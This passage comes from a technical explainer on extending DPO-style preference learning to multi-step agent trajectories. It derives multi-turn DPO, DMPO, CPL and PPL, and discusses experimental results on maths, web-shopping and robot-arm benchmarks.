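with $V_{H+1}=0$. These are the familiar value functions, except that they also count the KL penalties still to come. The normalising constant at step $h$ is now $e^{V_h(s_h)/\beta}$, so

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}=Q_h(s_h,a_h)-V_h(s_h).$$

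The log-ratio score of a single action is therefore an advantage. If transitions are deterministic, the expected value of the next state is simply the value of the state that the log records, and the right-hand side becomes $r(s_h,a_h)+V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-V_h(s_h)$. Adding this up over the trajectory, each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel, leaving

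$$\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}=R(\tau)-V_1(s_1).$$

Two trajectories with the same starting state share $V_1(s_1)$, so the difference between their scores is the difference between their returns, even if the trajectories have different lengths. If transitions are random, the luck term remains and the argument fails.

Xiong and colleagues credit much of this derivation to earlier work, including *From r to Q\** (2024) by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, which concerned single-turn chat. They focus instead on trajectories that contain messages from outside the model.

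The example has these scores at the optimum:

| Trajectory | Return | Score of the code | Score of the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code, right answer | 1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Working code, wrong answer | 0 | 0.24 | −0.72 | −0.48 |
| Crashing code, wrong answer | 0 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.48 |

Each total is the return minus $V_1 \approx 0.48$. The two failures have the same total, but the negative score falls on the answer in one and on the code in the other. Although no label identified the faulty step, the optimal policy can distinguish them because working code sometimes leads to a right answer and crashing code never does. This is very useful when trajectories are long and labels cover only whole runs, but a policy fitted to a few thousand pairs will locate mistakes less reliably than the exact optimum.

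### Mathematics with a code interpreter

The resulting loss, which Xiong and colleagues call multi-turn DPO, is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi(a^+_h\mid s^+_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+_h\mid s^+_h)}-\beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi(a^-_h\mid s^-_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-_h\mid s^-_h)}\Big),$$

where the plus and minus signs mark the preferred and the other trajectory. The sums cover only the model's own text and mask the interpreter's output. (The formula in the paper has the two sums the other way round. This must be a slip, since minimising it would train the model towards the losing trajectory.)

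Xiong and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 510,000 worked solutions that used code. They then had it attempt each training problem 30 times, with at most six rounds of reasoning and code per attempt. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, and each preference pair consisted of one right and one wrong attempt at the same problem. Models sometimes gave a remembered answer despite faulty reasoning, so the researchers also removed right attempts that ignored an error message just before the end. They ran three rounds of training on 15,000 to 20,000 pairs each, collecting new attempts from the updated model before each round.

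For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 model, the percentages of correct answers rose as follows:

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| After round 1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| After round 2 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| After round 3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |

Three other models also improved, by 2.2 to 4.5 points on GSM8K and 3.5 to 4.8 on MATH.

An offline learner can only do the equivalent of round 1, which accounts for 4.0 of the 6.4 points gained on GSM8K and 3.0 of the 5.1 gained on MATH, or about three fifths of the gain. The rest came after the model had generated new data. But the later rounds also used new problems, because the researchers had split their 60,000 problems into three separate sets. They did not train one model offline on pairs from all 60,000, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain required fresh attempts and how much only required more problems.

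Round 1 is also an unusually favourable case of offline learning, with three advantages that a hospital with a log of treatments does not have. The data came from the starting model and an earlier checkpoint of it, so $\mu$ was very close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The labels were nearly free of error. The researchers decided when to stop training by testing the model every 50 steps on held-out problems, which required running the interpreter.

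Still, the losing attempts helped. Training only on the model's correct solutions, a common alternative that needs no preference loss, reached 79.2% on GSM8K and 47.3% on MATH. Multi-turn DPO beat both scores after one round.

The optimal policy's formula suggests a limit on these gains, since it only reweights what $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ already does. Xiong and colleagues found a similar limit in practice when they drew many solutions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any was correct. With more than 16 solutions per problem, the trained models solved about as many problems as the starting model. Preference training had made correct solutions more frequent without noticeably increasing the range of problems the model could solve.

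Two of their other findings matter for anyone who has only a fixed log. The first is that a smaller $\beta$ gave a larger improvement in round 1, but over three rounds a middling value of 0.1 did best, apparently because models with a very low $\beta$ soon produced attempts that were too similar to learn much from. An offline learner never collects another round of data, so it can ignore this loss of variety, though a low $\beta$ still risks moving too far from the data.

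The researchers also found that training can make the preferred trajectories less probable. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it can fall even when both trajectories become less probable, as long as the losing one falls further. In early experiments with a high learning rate, the model's reasoning collapsed after a few steps. Lower learning rates prevented this, and the researchers think that training on the model's own recent attempts also helped. They reason that if the losing trajectory is already very improbable under $\pi$, its gradient is much larger than that of the preferred one. Logs from an unfamiliar behaviour policy may well contain such trajectories.

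A common remedy is to add a term that rewards the policy for giving the preferred trajectory a high probability. With the fully fine-tuned model, adding the term reduced the final results to 81.7% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH. With a model that had barely been fine-tuned, it raised the results after one round from 57.8% to 61.0% on GSM8K and from 27.9% to 30.1% on MATH. Whether the term helps seems to depend on how well the starting policy already does the task.

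*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares multi-turn DPO on a fixed data set with an online version. The test is SOTOPIA, where a language model converses to achieve a private goal and another model scores its success from 0 to 10. On the hard scenarios, going online raised DPO's score only slightly, from 6.40 to 6.68. Switching to reinforcement learning helped much more: GRPO, which compares groups of fresh runs and uses their scores directly, reached 7.92. SOTOPIA is a harsh test of the DPO loss because the derivation above does not apply to the other speaker's replies, which are not deterministic.

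### Penalising visits instead of actions

Shi and colleagues also extend DPO to many steps, with Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO). They conclude that $Z(s)$ cannot cancel over a whole trajectory because it depends on the current state. That would be true if we applied the one-decision formula separately at each step with the immediate reward. The derivation above uses $Q$ in place of the reward, which lets the state terms cancel one another when transitions are deterministic. The problem DMPO sets out to solve therefore does not arise in that setting, but its loss is different and may have merits of its own.

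The derivation starts by penalising differences in how often the policies visit each state-action pair, using the discounted occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi\,\big\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big).$$

This has the same form as the one-decision problem, with state-action pairs in place of actions. Its solution, if we ignore whether any policy can produce it, is $d^*(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$. There is now a single constant $Z$ for the entire problem, and

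$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Comparing two trajectories means subtracting one's sum of discounted rewards from the other's. Over $T$ steps, the constant adds $(1+\delta+\dots+\delta^{T-1})\,\beta\log Z$ to the sum, so it does not cancel when the trajectories differ in length. With $\delta = 0.5$, for example, the factor in brackets is 1 for a one-step trajectory and 1.75 for a three-step one. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's sum by its own factor, which leaves exactly one $\beta\log Z$ on each side, and the two cancel.

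With this length normalisation, the model assumes that the judge compares weighted averages of the rewards instead of totals. Suppose every step has a reward of −1. A judge who compares totals prefers a run of two steps to a run of four. After normalisation both runs score −1, so the model predicts a 50% chance that the judge prefers either one. This is a drawback for tasks in which people care about speed.

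The last step is to turn occupancy ratios into action probabilities. Because the state is the whole history, the ratio at step $t$ is the product of the action ratios up to and including $t$, as in the previous section. (The formula in the paper stops one action short, but its final weights include that action.) Collecting the terms in which the action at step $t$ appears gives its total weight:

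$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\delta^t+\delta^{t+1}+\dots+\delta^{T-1}}{1+\delta+\dots+\delta^{T-1}}.$$

This fraction simplifies to the formula given earlier, whose weights for three steps and $\delta=0.5$ were 1, 0.43 and 0.14. The loss is the same as in multi-turn DPO, except that it multiplies each log-ratio by $\phi(t,T)$.

As $\delta$ approaches 0, only the first action counts. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the weights for a three-step trajectory approach 1, 0.67 and 0.33, so later actions count for less even with almost no discounting. No value of $\delta$ gives DMPO the equal weights that multi-turn DPO uses.

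As the slipping robot showed, there may be no policy that can produce $d^*$. Shi and colleagues attribute this to defining the state as a history, which is also what makes the product formula valid. The maths example shows that the problem remains even when transitions are deterministic. Without discounting, the reference policy spends 25% of its visits writing working code and 25% answering after it. The ideal occupancy measure multiplies only the visits that earn a reward, which are the right answers, so it assigns 14% of visits to writing working code and 58% to answering afterwards. But the model cannot answer after working code more often than it writes working code. The "good approximation" that Shi and colleagues claim therefore needs support from experiments.

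They tested DMPO on WebShop (buying a product that fits a description from a simulated online shop), ScienceWorld (text-based school science experiments) and ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). The preferred trajectory in each pair came from an expert, and the other came from a language model that had been fine-tuned on the experts' runs. In the first set of experiments, the losing trajectories included many with repeated actions or meaningless words. The average rewards, over three random seeds, were:

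| Test | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Llama 2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO wins eight of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.025, and some of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. The largest difference in the table, 0.041, favours DPO.

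Removing the noisy losing trajectories raised the Llama model's WebShop score with DMPO from 0.666 to 0.701, a gain of 0.035, compared with 0.025 from switching losses. With clean data, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop and 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, while fine-tuning on expert runs alone scored 0.631 and 0.568. DMPO beat ETO, which applies DPO repeatedly while exploring the environment, by only 0.003 on WebShop but by 0.039 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks.

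The best discount factor $\delta$ was small with noisy data and larger with clean data. This makes sense if the noise comes mostly late in a trajectory, where a small $\delta$ gives it little weight. A small $\delta$ would be a poor choice for a log in which the decisive mistakes come late. DPO's results fell quickly as the noisy losing trajectories became longer, while DMPO's held steady.

### Finding the steps that matter

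More recent work mostly keeps the DPO loss and tries to get more information about individual steps. Liu and colleagues use it to train a separate model whose only job is to score steps. Their method, iStar, alternates between two kinds of update. A scoring model $\pi_\phi$ learns from pairs of better and worse trajectories with the multi-turn DPO loss, using the latest version of the agent, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, as the reference. Each action in a new run then gets the reward

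$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

which is the per-step score from the maths example. The method standardises these rewards across a group of runs at the same task and adds them to a similar measure of how well the whole run went. The agent then learns from the sum by reinforcement learning.

On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with iStar had a success rate of 86.5%, compared with 77.4% when the same reinforcement-learning algorithm used only final outcomes. On a visual version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the rate rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. On SOTOPIA, scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on the ten-point scale. These are gains of about 2% and 7%, although Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%.

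The scores also seem to carry information that a hand-made step reward lacks. In Sokoban, the game's own rewards and penalties for each move brought success to 87.5% in a single run, compared with 93.0% for iStar. Scoring individual tokens instead of whole steps worked less well in both environments. However, these results come from online training, in which the agent generates new runs throughout. Liu and colleagues also leave out the KL penalty because it lowered WebShop success from 89.1% to 82.8%. An offline learner can train the scoring model on its log, but it has no new runs to score and needs the penalty more.

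Another difficulty is that two good ways of doing a task may differ in length and structure. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate phone apps. A user who cares about privacy may want the agent to refuse permissions and log out afterwards, while another user wants the quickest route. Eight annotators recorded runs in both styles for 151 tasks. For each style, the run recorded in that style is the preferred one.

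TIPO compares the preferred and rejected runs step by step. It fills gaps in the shorter run with a "no action" placeholder, computes a DPO score difference $z_t$ for each aligned pair of steps, and uses the loss $-\log\sigma(m_t\,\alpha_t\,z_t)$. The weight $\alpha_t$ is large when the two steps differ in how well they protect privacy, according to a set of scoring rules. The gate $m_t$ is 0 when the preferred run has a placeholder at that step, and 1 otherwise.

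The total log-ratio score can compare trajectories of any length, so it doesn't need this alignment. TIPO's step-by-step comparison also loses part of DPO's justification, because $Z(s)$ cancels only between actions in the same state, and once the runs have diverged, the two aligned steps belong to different screens. TIPO does give the learner information about which steps matter, but this information comes from the scoring rules, not from the trajectory labels.

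With a 3-billion-parameter model, TIPO and DPO matched the recorded steps about equally well (65.6% and 65.3%). TIPO did better on compliance, which measures how closely the agent reproduced the actions typical of the requested style. It scored 46.2, compared with 36.9 for supervised fine-tuning alone and 31.9 for DPO, so preference training with plain DPO reduced compliance. The agent also produced recognisably different runs for the two kinds of user in 66.7% of test tasks with TIPO and 59.3% with DPO. Both percentages are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that there were 27 test tasks and that TIPO led by two. The results give some evidence that DPO can perform poorly on such pairs, but the study is too small to show how well TIPO corrects this.

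*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the alignment problem by creating pairs that share their history up to one decision. The method restores the environment to a chosen point in a tool-using agent's run and lets the agent try alternative actions from there. A program decides which action to prefer by checking the eventual outcome of each continuation. DPO then trains only on the turns that differ. Because the alternatives start from the same state, this is close to the one-decision case in which $Z(s)$ cancels exactly.

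Preference training came after supervised fine-tuning on 30,395 successful trajectories, and most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning:

| Tool-use benchmark | Original model | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4, multi-turn | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

DPO contributed 2.2 to 3.4 points, less than a tenth of the total gain in each case. It also required an environment that Yuan and colleagues could restore and rerun at will. Someone with a fixed log could at most look for trajectories that share a beginning, and in long logs there may be few. The method produces better pairs, but it loses one of the original advantages of DPO, which was that it needed no simulator.

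### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

The claim that direct fitting and the two-stage route lead to the same policy assumes that $\pi$ can represent any set of action probabilities. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers, so changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan and colleagues show that the two methods can then produce different policies, even with unlimited preference labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

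Every policy in the available class corresponds to a reward function, namely its log-ratio score. If the judge's true reward is among these functions (up to a constant for each state), DPO finds it and the right policy. Otherwise, DPO selects the function whose predicted preferences are closest to the judge's on average. This average weights each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data, so the resulting policy depends on which pairs people compared.

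Their example has one prompt and three answers, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and chooses the answers with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each answer has probability one third and the mean reward is 2. Raising $\theta$ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

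Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the third answer, and $\beta=10$. The rewards of these two answers differ by 1, so DPO sets $\theta\approx 0.1$ to make the difference in their scores, $\beta\theta$, equal 1. The probabilities become about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. The best answer is now the least likely, and the mean reward has fallen to 1.97, even though the judge was right about every comparison on average.

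If nearly all the comparisons had been between the first and second answers, DPO would have set $\theta\approx-0.05$ and the mean reward would have risen to 2.02. The two-stage route gives about the same result once its reward model has learned the three rewards. It then optimizes $\theta$ for the trade-off between expected reward and the KL penalty, regardless of how often people compared each pair.

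These proofs cover single decisions and large values of $\beta$, which keep the policy near its starting point. They do not show how often the problem occurs in real language models. But the cause remains in trajectories with many steps, because the same limited set of parameters has to produce the action probabilities at every step. Collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't help, because the failure occurs even with unlimited data.

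The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the scores during training. These let the fitted reward differ from anything the policy class can express, but only in ways that would not change the outcome of the two-stage route. In the example, a small change in $\theta$ affects the mean reward only through the difference between the first two rewards. The auxiliary variables may therefore add the same amount to the first two answers and any amount to the third. With $\theta=-0.05$, the policy's own scores are about −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding 2.5, 2.5 and 1 gives 2, 3 and 1, which fits all the comparisons, and the policy has moved towards the best answer. The log must still contain some comparisons involving the second answer, because otherwise nothing determines $\theta$. Gopalan and colleagues report that language models trained with AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences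 better than those trained with DPO.

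## Reading preferences as judgements of decisions

Multi-turn DPO needs deterministic transitions because it assumes the judge compares returns. But a clinician who reads two treatment histories might prefer the one with the sounder decisions, even if that patient did worse. If judges label trajectories this way, a learner can fit a policy to the labels without assuming deterministic transitions.

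Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue for this view in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In the usual model, which they call the partial return model, a judge who sees two segments adds up the rewards inside each one. In their regret model, the judge considers how far each segment departs from optimal behaviour:

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_h\big[V^*(s_h)-Q^*(s_h,a_h)\big]=-\sum_h A^*(s_h,a_h).$$

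The Bradley-Terry formula then uses negative regret as a segment's score. A segment with only optimal actions has a regret of 0, and each suboptimal action increases it.

Suppose a robot is crossing a grid to reach a goal, and every step costs 1. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a return of −2, so the partial return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Each step away has an optimal advantage of −2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it. The regrets are therefore 0 and 4, and the regret model gives the first segment a 98% chance of being preferred.

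When transitions are deterministic, the values between the first state and the last cancel, as they did for multi-turn DPO:

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big[R(\tau)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big].$$

The regret model thus adds to the return how good the situation was at the start and at the end. These additions make no difference if both trajectories are complete runs from the same starting state, because the starting values cancel and there is no future left to value at the end. This is the case for two complete attempts at the same maths problem with a deterministic interpreter. The choice of model matters when the trajectories are fragments of runs, when they start in different states, or when transitions are random.

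Knox and colleagues also prove that labels which follow the regret model are more informative. With unlimited labels for every possible pair of segments, they always determine the set of optimal policies, but labels that follow the partial return model may not. In the grid, for example, adding 2 to every reward turns a cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1. This adds the same amount to all segments of equal length, so the partial return model predicts exactly the same labels. But the best policy now avoids the goal, because reaching it ends the run and stops the gains. (Such a shift is harmless when every run lasts exactly $H$ steps, as in the earlier sections.)

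The regret model, however, assumes that the judge knows much more. The optimal advantage depends on what would probably have happened after each action, so a judge must know something about the transition dynamics to assess it. The learner can learn without a model of the environment partly because the clinician already has one. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption will be less accurate where the judge has less expertise.

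### The delivery game

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination was worth 50 and hitting a sheep −50. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, and some squares held a coin (+1) or a roadblock (−1). The instructions presented these as dollar amounts. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

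They fitted each model's scale on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The last column below gives the average loss as the geometric mean probability that the model assigned to people's actual choices.

| Model | Average loss | Probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicts the choices better, although both models perform close to chance. People also seemed to care about where a segment ended up. Among pairs with the same difference in return, they tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects had improved more.

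The regret model, the better of the two, also needed fewer labels. The researchers learned a reward from the human preferences under each model and computed the best policy for that reward. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies. With roughly 20 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often. These comparisons included a second batch of preference data that the researchers had collected purely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, the partial return model's policies did worse than choosing actions at random.

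But every transition in the game was deterministic, so the study could not test whether people forgive bad luck. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe another kind of judge, who compares the change in expected return:

$$R(\tau)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}})=\sum_h A^*(s_h,a_h)+\text{luck term}.$$

The luck term sums how much better or worse each step turned out than one could have expected when the action was taken. It is zero in the delivery game, so there this judge would give the same labels as one who follows the regret model. The human evidence therefore supports the idea that people consider a segment's starting and final states, but it doesn't show whether they judge decisions or outcomes when a good decision turns out badly or a bad one turns out well.

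### From advantages to action probabilities

The regret model was hard to use at first because the learner had to recompute optimal values each time the estimated reward changed, before it could compute any regrets. Knox and colleagues approximated these values in small grid worlds, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, removes the need to compute them.

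They start from an objective that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{h}\big(r(s_h,a_h)-\beta\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is an entropy bonus. With a finite set of actions, it is the KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, apart from a constant. The backward solution from the previous section therefore still works. With the reference policy left out, it gives

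$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)=\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

This holds for every state and action, whatever the dynamics. The transition probabilities affect $Q^*$, which averages over the possible next states, but $\pi^*$ is computed from $Q^*$ in the same way whether there is one possible next state or many. At the parcel robot's doorway, where the two values are 9 and 8, the optimal policy with $\beta=1$ takes the long way with probability 0.73. The advantages are $\log 0.73\approx-0.31$ and $\log 0.27\approx-1.31$, which differ by 1, as the two values do.

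Multi-turn DPO then had to turn the sum of advantages into a return, which is where it needed deterministic transitions. CPL assumes that the judge already compares sums of advantages, so it can skip that step. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_h\log\pi(a^+_h\mid s^+_h)-\beta\sum_h\log\pi(a^-_h\mid s^-_h)\Big).$$

This is the multi-turn DPO loss without the reference policy. Hejna and colleagues also derive a version for a judge who compares KL-penalised advantages. That version includes the reference policy and, without discounting, is the same as multi-turn DPO. The same formula therefore suits someone who judges returns if transitions are deterministic, and someone who judges decisions under any transitions. Whether random transitions harm the method depends on how people produced the labels.

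CPL recovers the optimal policy if it has unlimited labels that follow the optimal advantage and a policy class that can represent any policy. Valid advantages must satisfy $\sum_a e^{A^*(s,a)/\beta}=1$ in every state. This is hard to enforce in a separate network trained to predict advantages, but advantages derived from a policy satisfy it automatically because the policy's probabilities sum to 1.

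The entropy bonus changes what the advantage means. The long way is still the robot's best choice, but its advantage is now −0.31 instead of 0 because the optimal policy sometimes goes the other way. With a finite set of actions, each additional decision in a segment tends to lower the segment's score, so comparing segments of equal length is safest. The human evidence is about the ordinary advantage, which the advantage with the bonus approaches as $\beta$ shrinks.

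### Actions that nobody compared

With a limited log, many different policies can have the same CPL loss. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. The data contain only comparisons between the first two actions, and each wins half the time. The loss depends only on the ratio of the first two actions' probabilities, so a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 both fit these labels perfectly. The second policy mostly chooses an action that does not appear in the data.

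The remedy is to multiply the losing segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_h\log\pi(a^+_h\mid s^+_h)-\lambda\,\beta\sum_h\log\pi(a^-_h\mid s^-_h)\Big).$$

Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount now lowers the loss, so training favours policies that stay with the logged actions. In the example with $\beta=1$, both policies had a loss of 0.69 before the change. With $\lambda=0.5$, the first has a loss of 0.88 and the second 1.43. However, the formula no longer matches the preference model assumed for the judge, so the proof that CPL recovers the optimal policy does not apply.

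### Robot arms and human labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The logged data came from policies that succeeded about half the time, cut into segments of 64 steps. A fully trained agent supplied the labels, using its own value estimates to calculate each segment's regret. In the dense data set, the learner had 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair. In the sparse one, it had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, list CPL's reported success rates when the policy received the state directly instead of camera images:

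| Task | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Button press | 24.5% | 29.8% |
| Door open | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| Drawer open | 83.6% | 79.1% |
| Plate slide | 61.1% | 56.4% |
| Sweep into | 70.4% | 81.2% |

The main competitor was P-IQL, which learns a reward from the preferences and then runs an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm on it. CPL beat P-IQL on five of the six tasks with the sparse data. When the policies worked from images, CPL did better on four tasks and tied on one with dense labels, but the two methods were about equal with sparse labels. CPL was also smaller and faster to train, because it trains only a policy. It had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for P-IQL.

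These results show that CPL can learn well from labels that follow its own assumption. They are not evidence that people produce such labels. The simulator's physics is also deterministic, so the experiments do not test whether the method tolerates random transitions, which is its main theoretical advantage.

A smaller experiment used human labels for two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. Each data set had only 100 or 500 labels, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict which of two segments the person would prefer. They then used it to label many more pairs for CPL. Preference Transformer, in the table below, uses the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as P-IQL but learns its reward with a larger sequence model. The "expert" data include runs by a good policy, and the "replay" data come from a policy's earlier training.

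| Data | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL did much better than the other methods on one data set and much worse on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels in the second data set did not follow the regret model, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. If it is right, a mistaken assumption about the labeller can greatly reduce performance even when transitions are deterministic.

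### Which policy produced the segment

Cho and colleagues object that the optimal advantage treats every segment as if the optimal policy had produced it. $Q^*(s,a)$ assumes that the optimal policy takes over after the action $a$, but logged segments come from a behaviour policy $\mu$, which may keep making mistakes. They therefore score an action by $Q^\mu(s,a)-V^*(s)$, where $\mu$ continues after the action. The two papers use the word "regret" for different quantities.

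In an example from Cho and colleagues, the optimal policy gets its best score, 20, by going through one state, while a weaker policy gets its best score, 10, by going through another. Labels for the optimal policy's runs favour the first state, and labels for the weaker policy's runs favour the second. A learning algorithm that does not account for the two policies treats the contradiction between these labels as randomness in the environment. They call this a likelihood mismatch.

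To train a policy on the new score, one has to write it in terms of action probabilities. Count the entropy bonus in the values of both policies. The future rewards after an action differ only through the next state, so

$$Q^*_h(s_h,a_h)-Q^\mu_h(s_h,a_h)=\mathbb{E}_{s_{h+1}\sim P}\big[V^*_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-V^\mu_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big].$$

In any one state, replacing $Q^*-V^*$ with $\beta\log\pi^*$ gives

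$$V^*_h(s)-V^\mu_h(s)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q^*_h(s,a)-Q^\mu_h(s,a)\big].$$

Substituting each equation into the other until the end of the run leaves a sum of KL divergences, and the score becomes

$$Q^\mu_h(s_h,a_h)-V^*_h(s_h)=\beta\log\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu,P}\Big[\sum_{k=h+1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_k)\,\big\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_k)\big)\,\Big|\,s_h,a_h\Big].$$

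The first term is CPL's score. The second is a penalty for how much the behaviour policy is likely to differ from the optimal policy later in the run. (Cho and colleagues also discount the later terms.)

Unfortunately, the second term brings back the transition dynamics. It is an average over the states that $\mu$ would visit after $s_h$ and $a_h$, and these depend on $P$. No ratio of action probabilities can make $P$ cancel here, so the learner has to estimate the average. Policy-labeled preference learning (PPL) uses the logged segment itself as the only sample of the future. It looks $L$ steps ahead and replaces the sum with

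$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\mu(a_{h+l}\mid s_{h+l})}{\pi(a_{h+l}\mid s_{h+l})}.$$

This requires no model of the environment, since the logged states came from the true dynamics. But a single future is a noisy sample when transitions are random, and dividing by $L$ changes the size of the penalty. The learner also needs the action probabilities of the policy that produced each segment. Where these are unknown, PPL assumes the behaviour policy took the recorded actions with probability 1.

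Cho and colleagues compared the methods on the same six MetaWorld tasks with new data. Their homogeneous data came from policies with a success rate of about 50%. The heterogeneous data also included runs from policies that succeeded only 20% of the time. Averaged over the six tasks, the success rates were:

| Data | Imitating preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous, dense | 58.4% | 62.7% | 50.9% | 68.2% |
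| Homogeneous, sparse | 55.4% | 68.7% | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Heterogeneous, dense | 42.7% | 52.3% | 34.1% | 57.5% |
| Heterogeneous, sparse | 44.0% | 57.8% | 40.4% | 66.2% |

PPL beats CPL by 17 to 21 points on the homogeneous data and by 23 to 26 points on the heterogeneous data. Its lead over P-IQL is only 3 to 8 points, and it wins only 14 of the 24 individual comparisons with P-IQL, but it uses about 6% as many parameters.

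CPL's results are surprisingly poor here. On average it does worse than imitating the preferred segments, and its success rate for bin picking with dense labels is 23%, compared with the 80% that Hejna and colleagues reported. The new data sets kept the steps after a task had succeeded, which the original data sets left out, and the new labels may have been noisier. On Hejna and colleagues' own data, PPL and CPL did about equally well. PPL's large gains therefore depend on features of the new data as well as on the mixture of policies.

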